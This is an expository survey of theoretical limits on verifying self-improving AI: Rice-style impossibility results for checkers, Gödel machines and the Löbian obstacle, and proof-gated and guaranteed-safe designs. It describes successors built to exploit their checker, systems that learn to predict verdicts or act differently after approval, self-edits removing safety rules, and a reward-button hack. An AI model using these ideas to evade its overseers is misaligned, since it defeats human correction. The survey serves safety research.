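Harm-checking concerns one program at a time. Moser and colleagues adapted the argument to self-improvement, where the checker *V* compares the present system *p* with a proposed successor *q* and should accept *q* only if it has a higher score *J*. Their proof uses a simple score, which is 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0. Then *q* is an improvement exactly when *J*(*q*) = 1.

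They next build a successor *q* that works as follows:

1. Run the checker on the pair (*p*, *q*).
2. If the checker accepts, output 0.
3. If the checker rejects, output 1.

To do this, *q* needs its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain it. The same technique lets a programmer write a program that prints its own source code.

*V* always finishes, so it must either accept or reject *q*. If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement, so *V* is not sound. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so *V* is not complete. The argument covers any score that depends only on what a program computes, such as the success rate on a benchmark or the expected reward in a game, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues also wrote the theorem and proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can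 check every step.

They acknowledge that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit example of a successor that exploits its checker. Developers know a milder version, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task. Developers often blame this on a badly chosen proxy, but *q* defeats even a checker meant to track the true score.

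The theorem doesn't show that such successors are common, or that a checker must fail on anything a real system would propose. It also doesn't show that the checker must accept something bad, since a checker that rejects *q* misses one improvement but remains sound.

### Search, randomness and secrecy

An overseer might not insist on a verdict for every proposal. It might settle for a search procedure that takes an AI's list of possible successors and returns one real improvement whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues show that no such procedure can succeed in every case, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. The generator can put a specially built *q* at the top and fill the rest of the list with copies of *p*. This *q* runs the search procedure and outputs 0 if the procedure chose *q*, in which case the procedure has chosen a program that is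 no better than *p*. Otherwise *q* outputs 1, and the procedure has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the checker can toss coins and only has to be right with probability at least 2/3 on each pair of programs. If it always finishes, however the coins land, only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible on a given pair. A program that tosses no coins could go through them all, calculate the exact probability that the checker accepts, and accept if this is at least a half. That program would always be right, which the first theorem rules out.

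This result bears on the concession by Alfonseca and colleagues that an overseer must at best accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The rate can be small only as an average over some collection of programs, because no checker can keep its chance of error at or below a third on every program. An average is also less reassuring when an AI chooses what to propose, since it may propose the programs that the checker is most likely to misjudge.

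Hiding the checker's code from the AI makes *q* harder to construct, but *q* still exists, so secrecy protects against a particular adversary without restoring the guarantee. That protection also weakens over time, because an AI that sees which of its proposals succeed can learn to predict the next verdict. A checker that changes with experience can't guarantee safety either, since at each stage some program defeats its current version.

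### Checking within fixed limits

Moser and colleagues also prove that a perfect search procedure is possible once the overseer sets limits. These are *T*, the number of steps for which a program may run; *B*, the number of proposals the procedure will consider; and a limit on the time spent generating each proposal. A bounded score *J*<sub>T</sub> replaces the true score *J*, and is 1 if the program outputs 1 within *T* steps and 0 otherwise. The procedure generates the proposals one at a time, skips any that take too long to produce, and runs each of the others for up to *T* steps. It returns the first one whose bounded score is higher than the present system's.

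This search always finishes, returns only programs that improve the bounded score, and finds an improvement if there is one among the *B* proposals. It can also be fast. With a thousand proposals, and a limit of a billion steps to generate each one and another billion to run it, the search takes about two trillion steps, or roughly half an hour on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

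The self-referential *q* now fails because it runs out of time. Before it can output anything, it has to run the search procedure, which in turn runs *q*. To finish within *T* steps, *q* would have to complete a full run of itself and still have steps left for its answer, which is impossible because a run can't be longer than itself. So *q* reaches the limit without an output and scores 0, which gives the procedure no reason to choose it. The limits can grow with the system, provided the procedure can calculate them before it starts.

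However, the guarantee applies only to the bounded score. A checker can establish that an update does no harm in the first *T* steps without ruling out harm at the next step, and Moser and colleagues show that a chain of accepted updates can raise the bounded score while the true score falls. Developers who test proposals under a time limit already work in a setting where exhaustive checking is possible. Their main difficulty is choosing a proxy for the true score, and they would face it even if the halting problem were decidable.

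### Whether safety survives the next change

So far the checker has had a particular successor to examine. An overseer might also want to know whether a system that is allowed to modify itself will stay safe.

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented a theorem they call the "incompleteness of foresight". They fix a measure of performance that depends only on what a program computes, and a threshold that some programs reach and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every possible successor whether it reaches the threshold. This limit applies equally to an AI judging its own proposals and to an outside checker. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem, as Moser and colleagues do, by judging only what a program does within a fixed number of steps.

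They also prove a second theorem, about programs that can read and edit all of their own code. Some series of edits can turn such a program into any other program, and the edits can change the part that evaluates edits. They conclude that the program can always edit a safety rule written into its own code, and that the rule must be enforced from somewhere the program cannot write to. The proof assumes an evaluator that accepts every edit, so it shows that a series of edits could remove the rule but leaves open whether a system with a working evaluator would ever make them. Still, an overseer who can't rule that out has good reason to keep enforcement outside the code the program can edit.

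In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) examines whether a system keeps its safety status when it changes. Let *x* be the code of the present system and Φ(*x*) the code of its successor, where Φ is a computable rule for turning each version into the next. The system keeps its status if *x* and Φ(*x*) are both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that if two programs compute the same thing, so do their successors. Whether a program keeps its status then depends only on what it computes. If some programs keep their status and others do not, Rice's theorem applies and the question is undecidable.

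In his example, the wanted property is that a program answers every input, and Φ deletes all of a program's answers except the one for input 0. A program that answers every input therefore loses the property, while one that never answers lacked it already and still does. No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether Φ changes its status.

He draws two further conclusions, neither of which follows in general. One is that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will be safe after its next change. The other is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Suppose Φ replaces every program with the same unsafe program. This meets all his conditions, and it is undecidable which programs keep their status, but only because it is undecidable which programs are safe to begin with. If the present system is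 known to be safe, we can tell that its successor will be unsafe.

The opposite case is more useful to an overseer. Suppose the chess program with the verified list of legal moves could rewrite its search method after every game, but not the routine that produces the list. Its play might keep changing for as long as it ran, yet no version would make an illegal move. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem, though the AI would lose some capacity to improve. He proves that certification conflicts with *unrestricted* self-modification, which he treats as part of what makes an AI general.

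### Supervising one AI with another

Gumbau Mezquita argues that replacing a simple checker with another AI only moves the problem. A supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do must itself be general. If it also modifies itself, nobody can decide in advance whether it will go on supervising correctly. An AI added to supervise it has the same weakness, as does each one above that, so there is never a guarantee that the top one will supervise correctly.

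A weaker supervisor, which judges a system by its outputs on a finite set of test inputs, fails for another reason, even if it can use a new and larger set after every modification. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems that each give safe outputs on exactly the inputs in the current test and unsafe outputs on all others, so every version passes even though it is unsafe.

These arguments rest on assumptions that an overseer can avoid. A supervisor doesn't have to modify itself, and one with frozen code can't lose its accuracy by rewriting itself. The weak supervisor in the proof sees only outputs, but reading code can establish facts about infinitely many inputs at once. For example, the code of a program that doubles whole numbers is enough to show, without running it, that its output will always be even. The results do show that testing outputs alone cannot give a guarantee and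 that stacking supervisors never removes the need to trust the one at the top, but they don't show that the top one has to be too complicated to verify.

### Checking some systems instead of all

The most common reply to these theorems is that an overseer doesn't need a checker for every possible program. CSER's response notes that programmers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and can write code to make this easier.

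Gödel's and Turing's theorems apply to any general-purpose computer. They imply that no general method can answer certain questions about all the programs it can run, but not that it will behave unpredictably in a given use. When it runs a clock program, for example, anyone can predict the display. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) overlooks this distinction when it infers from the theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

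One example that Alfonseca and colleagues used to support their case now partly undermines it. A "busy beaver" is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No single method can identify the busy beaver for every size. In 2021, they reported that it was still unknown for programs with five internal states, with about 40 candidates unresolved, and argued that a superintelligence would be far harder to inspect. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The winner stops after 47,176,870 steps. A problem with no general solution can therefore still be solved in individual cases, but this one took decades, even though the programs are short enough to write on one line.

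Designers can build systems that are easy to check instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a few components that provably have the wanted property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. This method is harder to apply to present-day AI because developers train neural networks rather than assemble them from parts whose behaviour they know. Self-modifying AI adds a further difficulty because it writes its own next version. The designer therefore needs a checker that rejects every proposed version for which nobody can supply the required proof.

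Such a checker is sound but not complete. Running a harmful program for long enough will reveal the harm, but no finite run can show that a program will never do harm. A computer could therefore list all the harmful programs by running every program a little at a time and noting each one that does harm. It could not also list all the safe ones, because then it could decide whether any program is safe by waiting to see which list the program appeared on, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. So every sound checker rejects infinitely many safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends one-sided limits of this kind from what a program computes to what it observably does, including actions that are not part of its output.

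*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects the limit to a case's complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Any fixed formal verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it can't certify every case that complies with the rules. The author takes this as a reason to have systems supply proofs, not to give up on verification. Moser and colleagues similarly conclude that checkers that require a proof with each proposal, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, are sound but miss infinitely many improvements.

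Which programs the checker rejects matters more than how many. The rejected programs might be needlessly convoluted versions of ones it would accept in a cleaner form, or they might include every system capable enough to be worth building. None of the theorems makes either possibility more likely.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no computable procedure can certify general intelligence both soundly and completely, even if the AI runs the procedure on itself. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement schemes in which an AI certifies its own generality are ill-posed. This conclusion applies only to schemes that need the right verdict every time, because a scheme that can tolerate rejecting some good successors needs only a sound test.

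### Real machines are finite

Turing's proof concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory and time. A real computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>*M*</sup> steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So in principle, someone could decide whether any program on it halts.

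Melo and colleagues build on this by noting that a single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always halts. If the input has *L* bits, someone could run the network on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs and use another program, a judge, to approve or disapprove each output. They admit that this is hopeless in practice. An input of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short text message, already allows more than 10<sup>300</sup> possibilities.

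Their practical proposal is a filter. The judge examines each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless stock answer. This provably prevents the system from giving an output that the judge would reject. They recognise that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The proof also covers only individual outputs, whereas harm can come from a series of outputs that each look acceptable.

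Melo and colleagues see loops as a threat to the guarantee. An AI agent calls its model repeatedly, and without a limit on the number of calls, it may never produce an output for the judge to examine. They would therefore require the system to halt, for instance by using a counter that forces it into a final state. They compare this to giving the AI a natural lifespan.

Even when a program is guaranteed to halt, no general method can decide whether it is always safe. For example, a program could take a whole number *n*, run another program *T* for *n* steps, and do harm only if *T* has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but it is harmful for some *n* exactly when *T* halts, so deciding whether it is always safe means solving the halting problem. An overseer therefore needs to limit the size of the input as well. The method of Melo and colleagues avoids the problem because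 it fixes that size.

Gumbau Mezquita answers them with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no program can decide whether a given statement holds in every finite structure. He argues that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, but a self-modifying system needs a guarantee that covers every finite configuration it might adopt, and no algorithm can provide one. This reply works only if the system can grow without limit. If an operator caps its memory, the system has a finite number of possible configurations, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply.

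His other, stronger objection is that the work of checking even one finite system can grow so quickly with the system's size that no computer could finish it. Perfect play in chess is computable in principle, for example, but no machine could examine all of the roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions. Melo and colleagues concede something similar, noting that a computer must be much larger than the one it checks exhaustively, and that an even larger one would then have to check that computer. Real machines are finite, so checking them exhaustively is logically possible, but it can still be infeasible. A guarantee for a large system has to come from reasoning about its structure, as with the program that doubles numbers.

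### Human judgement

The theorems apply to automatic procedures. Moser and colleagues point out that a checker that consults a person isn't automatic, so their results don't limit it. They take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop.

Human reviewers may also be unable to guarantee safety. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. A reviewer who follows a fixed checklist therefore has the same limits as a program. The theorems do not cover a reviewer who uses judgement, but there is no evidence that judgement can settle every case. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would never stop.

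A successor also wouldn't need to simulate a human reviewer to do what *q* does. Once it is in use, it can infer that the reviewer accepted it and behave differently from then on. However, human overseers can stop the system after approving it, an option the theorems leave out.

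## The case for proving each change safe before it is made

A checker that never accepts a bad change has to reject infinitely many good ones. Some researchers accept this limitation and would let a system rewrite any part of itself, any number of times, provided it first proved that each rewrite was good. An overseer would then only have to check the proof, which is a mechanical task no matter how clever the system that found it is.

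### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. The machine's starting program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, which are statements the machine takes as given. They describe how the hardware carries out each instruction, what resources each action uses, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may behave, and the text of the starting program. The searcher can therefore prove theorems about the behavior of the whole machine, including the searcher itself.

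The machine measures success by a utility function *u*, typically the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them, and looks for a proof of one particular statement, the "target theorem":

*u*(run this rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present program)

Once it has such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Until then it changes nothing.

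The right-hand side of the inequality is hard to exceed because keeping the present program includes continuing the search. Suppose the machine's expected reward is 100 units if it never changes. Rewrite A would raise this to 110 but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find rewrite B tomorrow and bring the total to 130, then keeping the present program is worth 130, and the target theorem for A is false. Schmidhuber calls his result global optimality, meaning that any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for a different one.

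He argues that a single proof also covers all later generations, because the value of a rewrite depends on the further rewrites it leads to. The machine can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better by the old one's standards. A developer who had written down the right goal could then expect the machine to keep it.

The global optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. To be sure that a rewrite is better, the developer also needs the axioms to be true. For example, an axiom that a bridge can bear ten tonnes may be consistent with all the others even if the bridge can bear only five.

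### Improvements the machine must miss

A Gödel machine ignores every improvement that it cannot prove to be one. Moser and colleagues explain why there are infinitely many of these, using their score of 1 for a program that outputs 1 and 0 for any other. A computer could list every change the machine would accept by generating all valid proofs one after another, but no computer can list every real improvement. A change is an improvement only if the present program scores 0, and a program may score 0 because it runs forever, even if no proof shows that it does. The machine must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to the list of accepted changes would give a full list.

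The machine misses some improvements even when the new program is obviously good. For example, a program that outputs 1 immediately is better than any program that runs forever, but the machine can't switch to it without first proving that the present program runs forever. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version, which accepts a rewrite if it is provably no worse than the present program. That version would accept the program that outputs 1, but it still misses other harmless changes.

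His reply to the general worry is that people can't do much either when no proof exists. This doesn't fit well with ordinary engineering, where people adopt most improvements because they did well in tests. His stronger argument is that the machine only has to prove which of two options is better, without calculating the value of either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

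Finding the proofs is the practical difficulty. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and divides its time among them. The longer the program, the smaller its share. If a program 100 bits long would produce the needed proof, its share is about 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, so the search could take some 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as running that program alone. The machine might find a faster way to search, but first it has to prove that the new way is better. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this difficulty by testing its changes on benchmarks instead of requiring proof.

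### The Löbian obstacle

For one proof to cover all later generations, the machine has to reason about proofs that its successor has not yet found. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to this reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They say a design "tiles" if an agent built to it would approve a successor of the same design, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

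Let *T* be a theory (a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them), and let □*P* stand for "*T* proves *P*". The obstacle follows in five steps.

1. An agent acts only when it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule.
2. The agent knows the successor's code, so it can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then □(*b* is safe).
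3. What it needs to prove is that if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is safe.
4. To close the gap, *T* has to prove □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe). The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will think of, so it needs this for every *b*.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. So *T* can close the gap only for actions that it already proves safe.

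The agent can therefore trust the successor only to take actions that the agent could have proved safe itself, one by one. That removes most of the reason for building a smarter successor. The agent can't solve the problem by adopting a theory that closes the gap for every statement, because those statements include "0 = 1", and the theory would then prove that 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem is surprising because □*P* → *P* seems to express only modest confidence in one's own reasoning. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and we add "*P* is false" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove *P*, because otherwise *P* would be true. But if *T* does not prove *P*, then adding "*P* is false" to *T* creates no contradiction. The enlarged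 theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. That can happen only if *T* already proves *P*.

### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the axiom that everything *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and so on. An agent using *T*<sub>3</sub> can approve a successor using *T*<sub>2</sub>, and so on down to *T*<sub>0</sub>, where the agent cannot approve any successor in this way. Starting from *T*<sub>1000</sub> allows a thousand generations, but each can prove less than the one before, even though the process is meant to improve them. A person could supply a stronger theory whenever the agents reached *T*<sub>0</sub>, but the next generations would then depend on that person's judgement that the new theory is reliable.

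Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions that avoid running out. One is an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next reliable. The sequence would stop only if standard set theory contained a contradiction, which mathematicians don't expect but the agents can't prove impossible.

In the other construction, every generation uses the same theory, which refers to an unspecified whole number κ. It includes the principle that if κ is above zero, whatever the theory proves about κ also holds for κ − 1. Suppose the goal is that nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps. A successor that starts one step later only has to keep things safe for κ − 1 steps, so the weaker guarantee is just enough. However, the agents can pursue only goals they can state in this form. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

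*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their paper, calls these constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". It points out that a simpler way to stay safe is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to find proofs. The first agent can then check each proof itself and never needs to trust the successor in general. But the first agent, the weaker of the two, must check a proof for every action, so the pair can act only as fast as it can check proofs.

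Real agents can't search through proofs of unlimited length, and nobody knows exactly how this limit changes the obstacle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of *P* must be, given a proof of □*P* → *P* that is *k* symbols long. If it is never much longer, an agent that can prove its successor trustworthy about *P* could prove *P* directly with similar effort, but trusting the successor could save work if the proof of *P* is sometimes enormously longer. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops exact trust and requires only that a system trust its successor approximately, and for a limited number of steps.

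### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The obstacle matters because an agent cannot instead check every action of a smarter successor in advance. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares (2015) made it a requirement of any theory of self-improvement that an agent reason about its smarter successors in general terms, because the agent, like a person, cannot foresee everything a smarter mind will do. They call reliable reasoning of this sort "Vingean reflection".

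In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) counts the programmers' decision to run Deep Blue against Kasparov as a case of reasoning about thoughts one can't predict in detail. An agent needs such reasoning even when it only thinks for longer. He gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. The player can't know what it will think in that minute, but the minute is worth spending only if those thoughts will be aimed at winning.

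The standard theory of rational choice is a poor tool for studying this. It defines the rational action as the one with the highest expected utility, and it assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that, under this assumption, an agent that knows its future self will act rationally can work out exactly what that future self will do, and no agent can be smarter than another with the same information.

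Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to agents that rely on formal proofs. A proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them, just as a proof that a program outputs only even numbers covers outputs nobody has calculated. The researchers thought proofs were the best model then available of abstract reasoning about a smarter agent. They didn't expect real systems to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but hoped the lessons would carry over to more realistic systems.

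Progress in extending these results has been slow. According to *Embedded Agency*, they apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any action meeting a fixed standard instead of looking for the best action. Agents that rely on probability instead of proof face a further difficulty, which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post introducing the 2013 paper, calls non-monotonicity. Unlike a valid proof, which stays valid whatever else the agent learns, a high probability can fall when new evidence comes in. An agent that approves a plan today may therefore have to expect a better-informed successor to reject it.

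### Agents that reason with probabilities

Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013, so agents that never demand certainty might trust their successors more easily. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) set out to prove that some of these agents do trust their successors. They ask when an agent that can change its future behaviour would not want to change it.

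Ordinary decision rules fail this test. In one thought experiment, a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while one that would refuse can expect nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that acts on what it now knows will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

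Demski and colleagues study "updateless" agents, which choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before they learned anything. An updateless agent pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself. The simplest kind fixes its response to every possible situation in one huge calculation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. The proof is that for any plan involving self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and is worth the same. But this agent has worked out all its future actions in advance, so it doesn't need to trust anyone.

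A more realistic agent decides what to do in each situation as it arises, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *r* to pressing red the other time, red has an expected payoff of 5*r* dollars and green 10(1 − *r*). It therefore presses red whenever *r* is above 2/3, even though green both times would pay twice as much as red both times. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself.

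For the more realistic agent, the main theorem needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and cannot force further modifications.
- Making the modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and later taking the same action anyway.
- The agent expects the choice it will calculate later to turn out at least as well as any particular choice it could name now.
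- The agent is certain that its separate choices will fit together, which excludes cases like the two buttons.
- The agent is certain that it will go on following its decision rule, although it need not know which actions the rule will select.

Given all five, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one. Forcing itself to take some action tomorrow is worth the same as taking that action tomorrow by choice, so it can't be worth more than the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow. The agent expects to do at least that well by choosing the best ordinary action today and following its own rule tomorrow, which it already knows it will do.

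This partly captures Vingean reflection, because the agent trusts its later choices without knowing what they will be. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, which comes close to breaking the rule against predicting the successor. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known ways of handling these without contradiction are impractical to compute.

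The theorem is also about keeping a decision rule, not improving one. Its agent has unlimited computing power, so it gains nothing from a faster or cleverer successor. Real systems modify themselves largely because their computing power is limited. Demski and colleagues hope to cover such systems using logical induction, a theory of how beliefs about mathematics should change as a reasoner thinks longer, but so far they have only conjectures. An agent that keeps its decision rule also keeps its goals, including any that its makers got wrong.

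### Programs that must prove their changes

Designers of programming languages have faced a smaller version of the same problem. A reflective language lets a running program change its interpreter, the software that carries out the program's instructions. Researchers built several in the 1980s and 1990s but largely abandoned them because it was so hard to establish anything about how programs written in them would behave. Mitchell Wand showed that in one such language, two pieces of code could be safely interchanged only if they were identical apart from the names of their variables.

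*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that it is time to try again to prove each change safe before it is made, because proof checkers have become practical and language models can propose a change together with a proof. The scheme has three components: the system that changes, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that admits only those with valid evidence. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it.

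Amin's example system is an interpreter whose rule for applying functions can be changed. In its notation, (+ 1 2) adds 1 and 2 to give 3. The first proposed change gives a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the numbers to give 24. The gate requires a proof that the change is a "conservative extension", which means roughly that it adds new behaviour without altering existing behaviour. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof, and the gate lets the change through. A second proposed change would double every numerical result. Because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, no valid proof exists, and the gate rejects the change.

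This guarantee survives any number of changes. If the first change preserves everything the original interpreter did, and the second preserves everything the modified interpreter did, then the second also preserves everything the original did. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, since no version of the interpreter has to prove that all future proofs will be reliable. Each change comes with a proof about that change alone, and the same small piece of Lean checks every proof.

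Trust is harder to establish when the gate itself can change. Amin allows such a change only if it passes another gate one level up. She lists the logic of this repeated self-reference as an open question.

Her example is far smaller than an AI system, and the property it preserves is narrow. A conservative extension keeps the old behaviour, but the new behaviour can be almost anything. The same check would have allowed a change that made (2 3 4) add the numbers and give 9. Someone still has to choose the new meaning. For a neural network, nobody can yet write down the old behaviour worth preserving in a form a proof could use.

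### A valid proof of the wrong thing

The main objection to proof as a safeguard is that a proof covers only the specification and the assumptions about the world that went into it. For example, under one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms for a Gödel machine, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input reads 11. Suppose the developers connect that input to a button, which a person presses whenever the machine has done something useful, at most 20 times an hour. The axioms describe the button correctly, including the fact that holding it down sends 11 once a second, as fast as the machine can receive it. The proof searcher then evaluates a rewrite that holds the button down with the machine's arm and deletes the rest of the program.

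1. With the rewrite, the machine earns 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 units an hour for as long as it runs.
2. Without it, the machine earns at most 3 × 20 = 60 units an hour until it switches to something better.
3. No other rewrite can earn more than 10,800 an hour, so waiting for one only loses reward.

The target theorem is therefore true, and once the searcher proves it, the machine runs the rewrite and never does anything useful again. This happens even though all the axioms are true and every step of the proof is valid, because the reward was only a proxy for the useful work the developers wanted. Schmidhuber himself remarks that in some environments, which he calls "uninteresting", a machine earns the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever, and it may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

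A proof can also mislead when the specification is right but the model of the world leaves something out. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the board's tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Someone who modelled only the parts of the board that seemed relevant could have proved that no signal would come in from outside, even though the real circuit received one.

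False assumptions can be especially damaging to a machine that adds its observations to its theorems, as a Gödel machine does. If the machine receives an input that its axioms rule out, its theory contains a contradiction. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber suggests expressing the machine's predictions as probabilities below 1, so that an unexpected observation need not create a contradiction.

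*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a machine can only assume how likely different environments are, and even that its own memory is reliable. It concludes that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That seems right for a claim such as "this change will not harm anyone", but it is too pessimistic for claims about code, such as Amin's, which rest on assumptions about little more than the computer and the proof checker.

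### Guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" accept that every proof depends on assumptions, and want those assumptions stated explicitly. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a programme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

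The world model can include uncertainty, so the proof may put only an upper limit on the probability of harm. People can inspect the model and argue about it, which they can't do with the assumptions inside a neural network. Supporters would also monitor the system in use and hand control to a simpler backup if events didn't match the model.

The usefulness of such a proof depends on how much people trust the model it assumes. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model is right, and the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overseer can only be sure that the chance of harm is below about 1.0001%. Tightening the proof's limit to one in a billion would make almost no difference to that figure, while halving the doubt about the model would nearly halve it.

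Andrew Dickson pressed this point in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs are about symbols and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need models and measurements far more detailed than anyone has. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce anything harmful to people, someone would need a mathematical account of which sequences harm the human body, and biologists are nowhere near having one.

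A narrower specification avoids some of this difficulty. The makers could prove that the machine's software sends the hardware only sequences from an approved list. They would not need to model the body, but somebody would still have to draw up the list, and the software would block many harmless sequences that nobody had approved. The proof also wouldn't stop anyone from opening the case and rewiring the hardware. These limits may be acceptable for a machine with one job, but a general AI that gives advice, writes software and runs laboratories has no obvious equivalent of the approved list.

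Better proof-finding would not remove the difficulty. AI systems now write long proofs that computers can check, but the overseer still has to decide whether the proved statement is the right one. Self-improvement makes that harder, because a more capable successor will probably discover that parts of the world model are wrong. If nobody may change the model, the proofs will cover less and less of what the system can really do. Letting the system change it would mean letting the system choose the assumptions behind its own safety proofs. The overseer could require approval for every revision, but would then have to judge scientific claims made by a system that understands the science better.

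## The case for developing in stages

An overseer who can't judge a very capable AI system alone could get help from a slightly weaker system that has already passed a safety assessment. Supporters of development in stages hope to reach superhuman AI this way. They would assess the safety of each version rather than require proof that each change is safe, and they would keep successive versions close enough in ability for each to help check the next.

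### The inductive argument

The plan follows the pattern of mathematical induction. To prove a statement for every whole number, a mathematician proves it for 0 and then proves that it carries over from each number to the next.

1. People check version 0, which is weak enough for them to examine without help.
2. If version *n* is safe and version *n* + 1 is only slightly more capable, people and version *n* together can find out whether version *n* + 1 is safe, and can fix it before using it if it isn't.
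3. Version 0 therefore helps people make sure of version 1, version 1 helps with version 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability.

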